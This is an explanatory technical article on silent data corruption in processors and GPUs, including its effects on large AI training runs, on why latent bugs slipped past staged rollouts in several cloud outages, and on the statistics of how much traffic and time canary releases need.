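Software can also check its own results. A checksum is a short number computed from data, and a program can recompute it later to see whether the data have changed. This works well for storage and networks but less well for arithmetic. If a core makes an error before it computes the checksum, the checksum matches the wrong data. Checksums also rely on instructions that are prone to faults. Some of Alibaba's CPUs computed checksums incorrectly, which made good data look corrupt.

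Running the same computation on two machines is more reliable, and a third machine can break the tie if their results differ. Wang and colleagues consider this too expensive for most applications, given how few CPUs are faulty, but reasonable for a small number of critical applications.

A calculation that checks another should run on a different core. After encountering a faulty CPU, the data-backup company Rubrik (2026) added a check that decrypts each encryption key immediately after encrypting it. This catches a machine that gives inconsistent results, but Slashdot's *How Reliable Are Modern CPUs?* describes a core at Google that encrypted data wrongly and then reversed its own error when decrypting. Rubrik's check would pass on that core, even though no other machine could read the data.

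### What corruption does to AI training

Companies train large AI models on thousands of GPUs. At each step, the GPUs measure the loss, which is how far the model's predictions are from the training text. They then calculate adjustments, called gradients, to the model's internal numbers (its weights) that would reduce the loss, and combine the gradients into one update. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) cites a warning from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, that one corrupted gradient can contaminate the update on every machine in the run.

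Silent data corruption is a routine problem in large training runs. Meta attributed six interruptions to it during 54 days of training Llama 3 on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google expected an incident every week or two while training Gemini. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training at ByteDance. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one incident about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, so counts of interruptions such as Meta's probably leave out many incidents.

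Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested the effect on real hardware in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*. They obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data, with every operation in a fixed order, so any difference in their results had to come from the hardware.

The errors at each step were small. In the worst case, the faulty gradient differed from the correct one by 5.1% of the correct gradient's size. When the researchers let the errors accumulate, the loss stayed almost identical on faulty and healthy machines, but their weights drifted steadily apart. One machine made no errors for 450 steps, and then its model began to drift too.

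A faulty machine can change a model without making it less accurate. The researchers also gave an existing model further training on question-answering tasks. On most of the faulty machines, it ended up about as accurate as the model trained on a healthy machine, and the two models' answers differed no more than if the training data had come in a different order. On some machines, however, the loss jumped. The model recovered in two cases, but in a third the jump came near the end of training, and accuracy on one task was 0% instead of 91%. Each model in these experiments trained on a single machine, so the results may not carry over to runs on thousands of GPUs. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics*, a follow-up on real faulty hardware, found that the damage depends on how stable the training is.

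In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately flipped bits in different parts of two small language models during training to see which errors do lasting damage. Errors in most parts caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. The most lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model draws on when it processes a new one. These errors barely changed the loss at first, so an engineer watching the loss would pay more attention to the less harmful errors.

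The size of an error also depends on how computers store numbers. A floating-point number is a fraction multiplied by a power of two, with the exponent stored in its own bits. If bit *j* of the exponent flips from 0 to 1, the number grows by a factor of 2^(2^*j*), or about 4.3 billion for *j* = 5. A flip from 1 to 0 shrinks it by the same factor. Gradients are usually tiny, so many of their exponent bits are 0 and a flip can make them enormous. Xia and colleagues therefore multiply the gradients by a constant so that more of these bits are 1 and a flip tends to shrink the gradient, which does little harm. They also compute the queries and keys twice and watch the other parts for unusual changes in size. These measures added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

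Deliberate errors may not resemble real ones. *TrainSDC* flipped four random bits in each of 100,000 numbers at a time, and other studies flip a single bit. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), which simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million hours of computing time, found that single-bit flips were a minority of the bit-flip errors. *TrainSDC* also assumes that a fault is brief and won't affect both calculations in the same way, so a GPU that gave the same wrong answer twice would pass its check. But Lei and colleagues traced all their incidents to permanent faults that recurred on the same GPUs.

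### Finding one bad GPU among thousands

A faulty GPU can cause errors that look like a bug in the training software. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SDCs in the Wild*, describe ten training runs at ByteDance that started from the same saved copy of a model. The loss jumped in the first two runs, but the next two were normal. It jumped again in four of the later runs, each time at a different step. A software bug would normally have caused the jump at the same step every time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. In another case, a GPU miscalculated while sorting data for different parts of a model, and the program later crashed in correct code. Engineers can spend weeks looking for a bug in such code.

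Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs. Testing before deployment had caught only 25% of the faults, and 40% appeared after about a year in service. According to the vendor, heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. For Alibaba's CPUs, tests before deployment caught 90% of the faults. GPUs that train AI models work at full load for months, which may explain some of the difference, but 23 is a small sample.

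The defective GPUs looked the same as healthy ones in the usual monitoring of temperatures, clock speeds, memory-error counts and performance counters. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of them, because many errors occurred only with particular operations and ranges of numbers. Adding detailed checks could even hide the fault. Two of the GPUs made fewer errors with the checks in place, probably because the checks changed the timing.

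ByteDance's solution, SDCHunter, repeats the work that went wrong. It splits the GPUs in half and has both halves replay the same steps from the same checkpoint. Healthy GPUs should produce identical results down to the last bit. The additions must happen in a fixed order, because computers round after each one, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). SDCHunter compares short fingerprints of the data at the points where one group of GPUs passes its results to the next. A mismatch identifies the suspicious group, and training resumes without it in under an hour. Engineers can then compare that group's calculations layer by layer to find the bad GPU.

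SDCHunter has found 40 defective GPUs, and it adds less than 4% to the running time. Zheng and colleagues report that it detected 100% of the confirmed cases, compared with 30% for the vendor's tools. But the test set was apparently the same 40 GPUs SDCHunter had found, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how many defective GPUs it misses. When the researchers inserted errors, it caught 91% of them. SDCHunter also starts only after something looks wrong, and most of the incidents Lei and colleagues found gave no such warning.

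Their system, AEGIS, checks calculations while training continues. One of its methods uses a property of matrix multiplication, the operation that takes up most of the training time. If *A* and *B* are matrices (grids of numbers) and **1** is a column of ones, then

(*AB*)**1** = *A*(*B***1**).

The left side adds up each row of the finished product. The right side computes what those totals should be without using the product, so a mismatch reveals an error. For matrices with *n* rows and columns, the multiplication takes about *n*³ steps and the check only about *n*².

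In AI training, however, the numbers usually have only 16 bits, so rounding makes the two sides differ even on a healthy GPU. Ma and colleagues found a check of this kind unreliable partly for that reason, and *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) adds that the multiplications run in vendors' closed software, which operators cannot modify. AEGIS avoids the rounding problem by using the more precise 32-bit totals that GPUs keep during a multiplication, which lets it detect errors about 10,000 times smaller.

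AEGIS's other method adds even less overhead. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. AEGIS compares fingerprints of the original and recalculated results, and this comparison found 12 of the 18 incidents. The whole system slowed training by 0.86% when it ran the higher-overhead checks on only a sample of operations.

Lei and colleagues also ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight faulty machines, and the tests found faults in two of them. Other engineers at ByteDance had measured a detection rate of about 70%, but these eight machines had already passed strict pre-deployment tests that removed GPUs with obvious faults. Tests run after a restart can also be misleading. One GPU passed them all, but its fault returned a month later.

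### Wrong answers from a model in use

Much less is known about corruption during inference, when a finished model is answering users. @Scale's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, a summary of a talk by the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes the effect on both training and inference as "poorly understood". An error during inference doesn't alter the model's weights, so the damage may end with one response. But a bad chip can keep serving users, and operators have no loss curve to watch.

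A slightly wrong number from a faulty chip may leave the response unchanged, or it may change one word and everything after it. Most AI services choose words partly at random, so an odd word doesn't necessarily mean a chip is bad. Software faults can also cause strange output. In 2025, compiler and configuration faults made Anthropic's Claude models produce wrong tokens (words or parts of words). Operators could look for bad chips by sending the same prompt to many machines with the randomness turned off, but even healthy machines can give different responses unless operators control the order of calculations as strictly as ByteDance does in training.

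## Why do latent bugs pass every stage of a rollout?

A latent bug is a defect in already deployed software that does nothing until a particular input, state or delay triggers it. A canary can miss a defective chip because the chip is in another machine, but it can miss a latent bug even though it runs the same defective software. In several large cloud outages since June 2025, a change passed every check its operator had set up and then took down the service. The checks failed for different reasons, and a fix that would have prevented one outage often would not have prevented the next.

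### A crash that came after the health check

Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that receives requests to a website and passes them to the site's servers. It runs at more than 210 locations and handles traffic for hundreds of thousands of customers. On October 29, 2025, it failed worldwide, from 15:41 UTC until 00:05 UTC the next day according to Cambrionix's *Azure Front Door and CDN Global Service Disruption* (2025). InfoQ (2025) lists Microsoft 365, Xbox Live and Azure's management website among the services that became very slow.

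*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains that before the outage, the service released some kinds of change much faster than others.

| Kind of change | Speed of the rollout |
|---|---|
| New program versions | Two to three weeks |
| Security data, such as signatures of known attacks | Daily, in stages, with more than 12 hours of bake time |
| Customers' own settings, such as where to send requests | 5 to 10 minutes |

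Customers' settings moved fastest because customers expect a new setting to take effect everywhere within minutes. These settings still went through a staged rollout with a canary. At every stage, error rates and latency had to stay within strict limits, and the software rechecked the previous stage. When a rollout finished, the system saved the new configuration as the last known good version.

Each server has a master process, which takes in new settings and manages several workers, the processes that answer visitors' requests. An update took five steps:

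1. The master loads the new configuration.
2. The master applies it to all the workers.
3. The workers use it for new requests, while requests already in progress finish with the old one.
4. The server reports success, and the rollout may continue.
5. The master deletes the old configuration from memory once nothing uses it.

The master counts what still refers to a configuration to determine when to delete it, and the counting code had a bug. On October 29, a particular sequence of changes, handled by two different versions of the software that translates customers' settings for the servers, produced a configuration that triggered the bug. The first four steps went normally, so the servers reported success before the master crashed in step 5.

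In an early review quoted by InfoQ, Microsoft blamed "an inadvertent tenant configuration change" (a tenant is a customer). Tiwari and colleagues later explained why the checks passed. Suppose a rollout takes *T* minutes to reach every server, and a bad change crashes each server *d* minutes after loading. A crash on the canary can stop the rollout only if *d* is less than *T*. If *T* is 10 minutes, a crash that occurs 15 minutes after loading hits every server.

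Because of the same delay, the rollout finished before the crashes began, so the system had already saved the harmful configuration as its "last known good" backup, a label that meant only that it had passed the checks. An automatic rollback would have reinstalled the configuration that was causing the crashes.

Recovery was slow because of another defect, according to a follow-up with the same title (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). A crashed worker normally restarts in under a second, but a crashed master takes down all the workers on its server. A master could restart in about an hour if it reused a local store of configurations that the server had already translated. On October 29, the defect, which was in the recovery process, discarded that store. Each server then spent about four and a half hours fetching and translating hundreds of thousands of configurations again before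 it could serve anyone.

### A trigger that arrived two weeks later

Google's outage of June 12, 2025, began with code that had been running without trouble since May 29. The code was part of Service Control, a program that checks every request to Google's cloud services against the customer's policies, including usage limits called quotas (Google's incident report, reprinted in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation*, 2025).

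Google added a new kind of quota check and released it region by region. Nothing went wrong, because the new code ran only when a policy called for it, and no policy did yet. Each successful stage therefore tested only the old code.

At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy that used the new check went into the database with some fields left blank by mistake. Quotas apply worldwide, so the database copied the policy to every region within seconds. The new code tried to read a missing value and had no error handling, so Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Google had released the code in stages but did not do the same for the policy data that triggered the crash.

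Engineers began work within two minutes and identified the cause within ten. The new code had an off switch, which they activated everywhere within 40 minutes. In some of the largest regions, however, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all read. Programs can avoid this with randomized exponential backoff, in which each copy waits a random time before retrying and the maximum wait doubles after each failure. Service Control lacked it, and recovery in one region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google's public status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first report.

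Google says it would have caught the bug before release if it had put the new code behind a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature on for a few internal projects first and then for more regions. That is true if someone had also added a policy of the new kind while the flag was on in only a few places. If Google had turned the flag on everywhere before the first such policy arrived, the blank fields would have caused the same outage. Google has also promised to copy worldwide data in steps and check for problems along the way, which covers both cases.

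Google also plans to make Service Control "fail open", or let requests through when a check breaks. For quotas, this would at worst let some customers exceed their limits for a while. Failing open would be a poor choice for a check on who may read private data.

Size can also trigger a latent bug. On April 24, 2026, Azure's East US region had an outage of almost 12 hours involving a service that delivers network settings to servers. Part of the service got stuck, and the automatic switch to a backup copy failed. A recent update had made the service slower at building such copies in very large zones (groups of datacenters), and East US has large zones. The problem had not appeared in testing or in the regions that received the update earlier.

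In March 2026, Azure updated the GPT-5.2 model with settings that the software running it did not yet support. The early stages had too few copies of the model for the fault to show before the rollout moved on, and customers in seven regions had errors for about 20 hours. Many of these were HTTP 400 errors, which normally mean that the customer sent a bad request, and Azure's monitoring treated them that way. Following Google's advice to exclude 4xx codes from a canary evaluation would also have hidden this fault. Azure has since set alarm thresholds for 400 errors that the service itself causes.

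### Gateways marked healthy before they were ready

In the ExpressRoute outage of September 30, 2026, the health check passed gateways before they had recovered their routing information. On an ordinary day, passing a gateway early may do little harm. Suppose the check passes *h* minutes after a gateway restarts, the gateway is ready after *r* minutes, and the update restarts the backup gateway as soon as the check passes. Then neither gateway works for *r* − *h* minutes. If *r* is only slightly larger than *h*, customers may see a brief interruption and dismiss it.

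On September 30, *r* became much larger. According to Azure, a temporary restriction had paused operating-system updates for a group of gateways. When it expired, many updates resumed within a short time, and all the restarting gateways requested their configurations from shared regional services. An earlier change had made each request slower to process. The surge of slow requests overwhelmed the services, so some gateways went without routing information for half an hour.

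The outage affected 33 regions and lasted from 20:30 to 02:15 UTC. Engineers paused the updates at 21:45, but the overload continued. They did not connect it with the earlier change until 23:55, and the outage ended only after they reversed that change. Engineers usually check the most recent changes first when looking for the cause of an outage, and this one had already been in service for some time.

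The pause had also undermined the staged rollout, because a backlog built up and then moved all at once. Azure planned to make paused updates resume in stages by October 2026. It expects to take until June 2027 to improve how these services shed excess requests.

Engineers can make the same mistake during a repair, when a high success rate makes an unfinished rollback look complete. In the East US outage, Azure began restoring the old version in one zone, and within an hour more than 99% of operations there were succeeding. The trouble returned six hours later because the rollback had not reached every group of machines in the zone.

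### Safe one at a time, unsafe together

On July 23, 2026, Azure's West US region was largely cut off from the outside world from 14:44 to 19:41 UTC, as W.Media's *Microsoft Azure outage* reports. The change responsible was a hardware repair that, like a software release, had to pass an automated safety check. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) counts seven contributing factors in Microsoft's review of the incident.

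Engineers asked to repair one optical device, which carries network traffic over fiber. Microsoft's software converts such a request into instructions that steer traffic away from the device before work begins. A bug expanded the request to include all the optical devices that connected one datacenter to the outside. The safety check then had to confirm that at least one of the datacenter's two independent paths would remain open.

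The check examined the devices one by one. The datacenter would stay connected without any one device, so each device passed, and the software withdrew the routes through all of them. The check didn't test whether the datacenter would stay connected if it lost them all together. The designers had never planned for a request that covered a whole datacenter.

Engineers had trouble finding the cause because the physical links still looked healthy and the symptoms suggested a routing problem with outside networks. Only the preparation for the repair had started, and Surfing Complexity guesses that the repair was therefore missing from the log of recent changes. An automatic system detected the failed devices and tried several times to restore them, but every attempt failed because the system needed the connection that the change had cut. The ExpressRoute gateways recovered by themselves because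 each kept its backup configuration locally.

Petri's *Microsoft* reports that Microsoft plans to improve its validation. The obvious fix is to test the whole request at once, which needs only one extra calculation. But two requests that are each safe could still be unsafe together if they arrive at the same time, so the check would also need a list of all work in progress.

Canary releases have a similar weakness, because a canary usually tests one team's change against the system as it is that day. Two changes can pass separately and fail together, as the settings and the software version did in the GPT-5.2 incident. If *n* changes are in progress, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or 190 for 20 changes, and no company is likely to run a canary for each pair.

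### Valid data with the wrong meaning

Google Maps once began showing the word "(balance)" after the names of some American cities. *The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026), a talk by a Google reliability engineer, traces the word to a US Census Bureau dataset that lists Indianapolis as "Indianapolis city (balance)". The Bureau uses the term for the part of a merged city and county that remains after excluding the towns that kept their own governments. The name is correct in census statistics but wrong on a map people use to find Indianapolis.

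No program crashed, because the name was ordinary text in a name field. Google's geographic specialists had evaluated the data before publication, but their tool could not detect a wrong city name. They also checked only some states, without a rule for choosing them. They found no problems in four states, while six others contained misnamed cities. Even if they had picked four of the 50 states at random, they would have had a 59% chance of missing all six.

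A small sample had made sense for earlier datasets because their contents were spread evenly across the country. The team had never imported city information from the Census Bureau before, and the errors in it were concentrated in a few places.

Users discovered the mistake. Engineers corrected individual names by hand and were slow to withdraw the dataset. They didn't know how many city names were wrong and at first thought a rollback was unnecessary. It was also unclear whether they or the team that had imported the data should decide.

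One of the planned repairs is to flag unusual characters, such as an opening parenthesis, in city names. This would catch "(balance)" but miss an outdated name spelled normally. Another is to compare new names with old ones and send large differences to a human reviewer, which covers more kinds of error and doesn't require guessing what the next error will look like. Barroso also warns against assuming that a better sample would have prevented the incident, since managers could have overridden a failed evaluation. The talk recommends an analysis method called CAST, which examines what each team believed at the time and why that belief seemed reasonable.

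### Changes that bypassed the rollout

Some well-known outages look similar but have a simpler explanation, because the change never went through the staged rollout, or went around it.

A latent bug crashed Azure Front Door servers on October 9, 2025, 20 days before the service's worldwide outage. New software had created faulty configuration data two days earlier, and the protection system stopped it from spreading. When engineers tried to clean up the data by hand, they bypassed the protection system and let the data past the canary. It then triggered the bug, which crashed servers as they loaded the data. According to a preliminary review reprinted by Boltrics (2025), a Microsoft customer, the failure rate peaked at about 17% in Africa and 6% in Europe. The remaining locations took over the traffic and slowed down. Microsoft's fix was to remove the ability to bypass the protection system,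 even for maintenance.

Cloudflare's two worldwide outages in late 2025 also came from configuration changes that skipped the rollout stages. BTW Media traces the faulty bot-detection file of November 18 to a change in permissions. The December 5 change was part of an urgent effort to protect customers from a security hole in React, a popular tool for building websites. Both changes exposed bugs in code that was already running. Cloudflare explains that one program was written to crash if a step failed, and the other looked up an object that did not exist. Both bugs caused visible failures immediately, so even a short canary stage would probably have caught them.

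The security company CrowdStrike had a similar failure in July 2024, when it sent a faulty data file to customers' Windows computers without a staged rollout. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines crashed.

The remedy for outages like these is to send every change through every rollout stage. That would not have helped on October 29, because the change had already gone through all of them.

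### What the repairs can and cannot catch

Microsoft's most direct fix to Azure Front Door was to make configuration processing synchronous, so that a server finishes processing a configuration before it reports success. Tiwari and colleagues report that each stage can now reveal any failure from an incompatible configuration within 10 seconds. This removes the delay that hid the October 29 bug, but it cannot reveal a bug that only an outside event triggers, such as an unusual request that arrives a week later.

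Microsoft also lengthened the rollout of customers' settings from 5–10 minutes to about 45 by adding stages and extending bake times. By the earlier inequality, a crash on the canary can now be delayed by more than half an hour and still stop the rollout. But Google's faulty code ran for two weeks without crashing, which is longer than any bake time a company would accept for customers' settings.

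Another fix is a process that Microsoft calls the Food Taster. It runs on each server, separately from the master and the workers, and loads every new configuration first. The master and workers load the configuration only if the Food Taster succeeds. If the Food Taster crashes, visitors notice nothing. In a drill in January 2026, engineers gave it a deliberately faulty configuration. It crashed, and the system stopped the update within about five seconds.

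The drill tested the kind of fault the Food Taster was built to catch. But it handles no visitors' requests, so it will miss a fault that appears only under real traffic. For example, a bug in the counting code might appear only while old requests are still using the old configuration, and the Food Taster never has any. The Food Taster also can't detect when a valid setting sends visitors to the wrong place.

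Fuzz testing, in which a program generates many strange or invalid inputs to see whether any causes a failure, suits the October 29 bug better than ordinary tests. Few testers would think of the exact sequence of changes that triggered it. But with 20 kinds of change, each handled by either of two software versions, there are 40^5, or about 100 million, possible sequences of five changes, even before counting the different values each setting can have. A fuzzer also needs a way to recognize failure. A crash is easy to recognize, but "Indianapolis city (balance)" looks like any other name unless somebody has written a rule against it.

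Cloudflare's main fix is Snapstone, which bundles a configuration change into a package and releases it with the same monitoring and automatic rollback as new software. Teams could do this before, but each had to build much of it themselves, and many didn't. They can now choose what to protect with Snapstone, from a data file to a single on-off switch.

Snapstone would very likely have stopped both of Cloudflare's 2025 outages early. But it depends on teams recognizing which kinds of configuration are dangerous, and on the damage appearing in the health signals. Azure Front Door already had gradual release, monitoring and automatic rollback when it failed on October 29. Cloudflare has also written coding rules for AI reviewers to enforce, and it says the reviewers would have rejected the code behind both outages. This removes bugs before they can become latent, but only the kinds covered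 by a rule.

Safety work can introduce faults too. An outage at Cloudflare on February 20, 2026, began with a change to automate the removal of customers' internet addresses from one of its services (Cloudflare, 2026). Staff had been doing this by hand, which was risky, and Cloudflare wanted a safer process as part of its repairs after the 2025 outages. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) points out that a system meant to improve reliability contributed to the failure.

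Some repairs limit the damage even when nobody predicted the bug. On Azure Front Door, workers now keep serving visitors with their existing configuration if the master crashes, and a faulty configuration no longer causes a server to discard other customers' configurations. Microsoft also planned for restarting servers to load only the customers who are usually active at that location and to load the rest when a request arrives, aiming for full recovery in under 10 minutes. But a bad configuration may then do nothing until its owner's first visitor appears, long after the rollout has ended. Microsoft expects such a fault to affect a single worker, which seems worth accepting to shorten a recovery that took more than four hours in October.

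### The price of waiting

Every fix that adds a stage also delays urgent changes. After October 29, an Azure customer blocking an attacker or correcting a setting had to wait about 45 minutes for the change to reach every location. By March 2026, with the Food Taster in place, Microsoft had cut the wait to about 20 minutes and was aiming for 15. The shorter rollout leaves less time for a delayed crash to appear on the canary, so Microsoft now relies more on the Food Taster to find such faults.

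Cloudflare judges that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but rarely necessary. Its two 2025 outages came from work where speed matters because attackers keep changing their methods. Cloudflare now updates its least critical groups of customers sooner and more often than its most critical ones. This protects critical customers from bad changes, but they could also receive an urgent security fix last.

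Whether to skip the stages depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose that one instant change in 1,000 causes a worldwide outage of 25 minutes. That averages 1.5 seconds of worldwide outage per change. The risk could be worth taking to stop an attack that is already reaching many customers, but not for a routine change that can wait until the afternoon.

As its most cautious safeguard, Microsoft lets some of its own critical services switch to a separate group of Front Door servers running on day-old settings. A harmful change then has a day to cause visible problems elsewhere before it reaches those servers, but most customers could not accept such a delay. Microsoft instead advises customers with critical websites to assume that Front Door will sometimes be unavailable and to set up another route for their traffic.

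## How much traffic and time does a canary need?

The traffic and time a canary needs depend on the fault. If a release breaks every request, a canary reveals it within seconds. If it breaks one request in 100,000, or raises the failure rate from 1% to 1.1%, the canary may need hours on a busy service and weeks on a quiet one. Some faults, such as memory leaks, take time to appear no matter how much traffic the canary receives.

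The arithmetic below assumes that engineers measure the canary separately, so that a 20% failure rate on 5% of the traffic doesn't appear as 1% across the whole service. The measurement also has to cover only the time the canary runs. In an example from Google, engineers judge a 30-minute canary by the number of errors per hour. That number can include errors that an unrelated event caused shortly before the canary started, so a harmless release may fail the canary test.

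### Rare failures

Suppose that a new version fails each request independently with probability *p*. As with defective chips, the chance of meeting no failure in *n* requests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, this must be no more than 0.05, so

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*.

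A fault that affects one request in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 requests to find. If a service receives 1,000 requests a second and sends 1% of them to the canary, the canary takes a little over eight hours to receive that many. With the same 1% share, a service that receives 10 requests a second would need about five weeks.

Drug-safety researchers use the same arithmetic in reverse. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, if none of *n* patients in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/*n*. This makes AWS's option of holding a stage until customers have called a function 100 times look weaker, because the true failure rate could still be about 3% after 100 calls without a failure.

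### Small changes

Most services fail occasionally even when nothing is wrong, so engineers have to determine whether the canary fails more often than the control. Both rates vary by chance, and a small difference needs a large sample to stand out. *Statistical primer* gives a formula for the number of observations that each group needs:

*n* = [*z*₁√(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

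Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates and *p̄* is their average. The value of *z*₁ depends on how often engineers will accept a false alarm when the versions are equally good (the significance level), and is 1.96 for 5%. The value of *z*₂ depends on how often they want to detect a real difference of this size (the power), and is 0.842 for 80%.

The table applies the formula to a canary that receives 1% of a service's requests, with a control group of the same size.

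| Failure rate, old and new | Observations per group | Time at 1,000 requests a second | Time at 10 requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4 minutes | 6 hours |
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 4.5 hours | 19 days |
| 1% and 1.01% | 15.6 million | 18 days | 5 years |

The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so detecting a change one-tenth as large takes roughly 100 times as much data. A bigger control group helps a little. If engineers compare the canary with all the other machines, nearly all the random variation comes from the canary, so the canary needs only about half as many observations.

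A power of 80% also means that the canary misses one in five regressions of the given size. A power of 95% requires about 270,000 observations instead of 163,000. A team that releases several times a day on a low-traffic service can't collect this much data, so its canaries can catch only large regressions.

### Faults that affect only some users

Suppose a release doubles the failure rate from 1% to 2%, but only for the 10% of users with old phones. The failure rate across all users is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 2% = 1.1%. An engineer who doesn't know that old phones are the problem has to distinguish 1.0% from 1.1%, which takes 163,000 observations per group instead of the 2,300 needed to distinguish 1% from 2%.

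In general, if a fault affects a fraction *f* of users, the overall difference is multiplied by *f* and the sample must be roughly 1/*f*² times as large. In this example, the exact formula gives a factor of 70 instead of 100, because a failure rate near 1% varies less by chance than one near 2%.

An engineer who suspects a fault on old phones can limit the comparison to people who use them. This takes 2,300 observations from old phones, which requires about 23,000 from all users, so the total sample grows only in proportion to 1/*f*. Targeting helps more when the fault affects fewer users. If it affects 1% of them, a targeted comparison needs about 232,000 observations per group and an untargeted one needs 15.6 million.

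This is a good reason to break down results by device, region and type of customer. But checking 100 kinds of phone separately also creates 100 chances of a false alarm.

### Many requests from one user

These figures assume that observations are independent, but requests from the same person often succeed or fail together. If someone's account triggers a bug and their app retries 50 times, the service records 50 errors, although they are only one piece of evidence.

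Suppose that each user sends *m* requests and that the outcomes of any two requests from the same user have a correlation of *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of requests needed grows by a factor of

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

With 20 requests per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the canary needs about 473,000 requests instead of 163,000. With a correlation of 1, the factor is 20, because a user's 20 requests provide no more information than one. Engineers who ignore the correlation will overestimate their evidence and get too many false alarms. A simple remedy is to count users who had a failure instead of failed requests.

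Requests handled by the same machine are also correlated, so 300,000 requests to one canary machine are weaker evidence than the same number spread over many machines.

### False alarms from many metrics

Davidovič and Beyer report that Google's canary software rejects a release if any check fails. By the formula given earlier, if it ran 12 independent checks that each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would reject 46% of harmless releases.

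The standard correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% among the checks. Each of the 12 then has a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, and the total stays below 5%. But *z*₁ rises from 1.96 to about 2.87, so each check needs about 75% more data for the same power. Following Google's advice to use at most a dozen metrics therefore makes canaries faster as well as less noisy.

Google's software also records how often each check has failed in similar rollouts and ignores a failure that is typical for the service. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if engineers keep retrying a dangerous release, the software eventually treats its behavior as normal and stops flagging it.

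### Checking early and often

Engineers want to stop a bad release as soon as possible, so they tend to check the results repeatedly as data come in. An ordinary statistical test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if they run it once, at a sample size chosen in advance. Each extra check makes a false alarm more likely, because random variation can produce a large difference.

In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) used a simulation at Netflix to measure how checking a canary repeatedly increases false alarms, which they had seen developers there do. They generated data for two identical versions and tested for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 per version. In 100 runs, two common tests raised 64 and 57 false alarms, whereas testing only once per run would have produced about five.

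Their solution is a sequential test, which keeps the total false-alarm rate below a chosen limit no matter how often anyone checks the results. It compares whole distributions instead of averages. For play delay, the time between pressing play and the start of a Netflix video, the test estimates the share of videos that start within each possible delay and draws a margin of error around the estimate. It reports a regression when the margins for the two versions no longer overlap. The test can therefore catch a release that leaves the average unchanged but makes the longest delays worse, which is important because people with slow connections are the most likely to give up.

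The ordinary margin of error, for 95% confidence at one fixed sample size, is

√(ln(2/0.05) / 2*n*).

The sequential margin, which holds at every sample size at once, is

0.85 √((ln ln(*en*) + 0.8 ln(1612/0.05)) / *n*).

After 1,000 observations, the ordinary margin is 4.3 percentage points and the sequential margin is 8.7. Halving a margin takes about four times as much data, so a test that can be checked at any time needs much more data to detect a small difference. If the difference is large, the sequential test can stop long before a fixed test would finish.

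In one canary, the test detected longer play delays after about 65 seconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device, and the test detected the problem in 11 seconds. Lindon and colleagues estimate that Netflix's earlier method would have taken 30 minutes or more in both cases.

Netflix would have missed the bug that stopped playback if it had measured only play delay, because a video that never starts has no delay to measure. It also counts successful starts, and the canary had too few. Engineers can count successes to detect other failures that produce no error message, as long as they know roughly how many successes to expect.

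Approving a good release takes much longer than rejecting a bad one. If two versions are identical, the test may never find a difference, so Netflix's engineers choose a difference that is too small to matter and stop the test once they can rule out a larger one. By the formula in their paper, ruling out a gap of more than two percentage points anywhere in the distribution can take about 330,000 observations per version.

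The Netflix test for counts assumes that events arrive at a steady rate, which is doubtful for a long canary because people watch more in the evening. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) offers a sequential test that allows the rate to change. If the canary receives 10% of the traffic and is no worse than the control, it should produce about 10% of the errors at any time of day.

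### Failures that need time instead of traffic

A larger canary can replace a longer one for catching rare failures, because 100 machines handle as many requests in an hour as one machine does in 100 hours. But if a program runs out of memory after nine days, adding machines won't reveal the problem on the first day.

*RESIN* (Lou, Chen and colleagues, 2022) traces one such leak at Azure to a fix for another bug. A program was waiting for changes to its configuration file, and developers limited each wait to five seconds so that the program could restart properly. After every wait, it asked the operating system for a new notification, even if nothing had changed, and each request leaked a little memory.

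That makes 720 requests an hour. If we assume each one leaked a kilobyte, the leak would take up less than a megabyte during a one-hour bake time and about 17 megabytes a day. A server with 10 gigabytes to spare would run out of memory after about 19 months. The program's own memory use also looked normal, because the lost memory belonged to the operating system.

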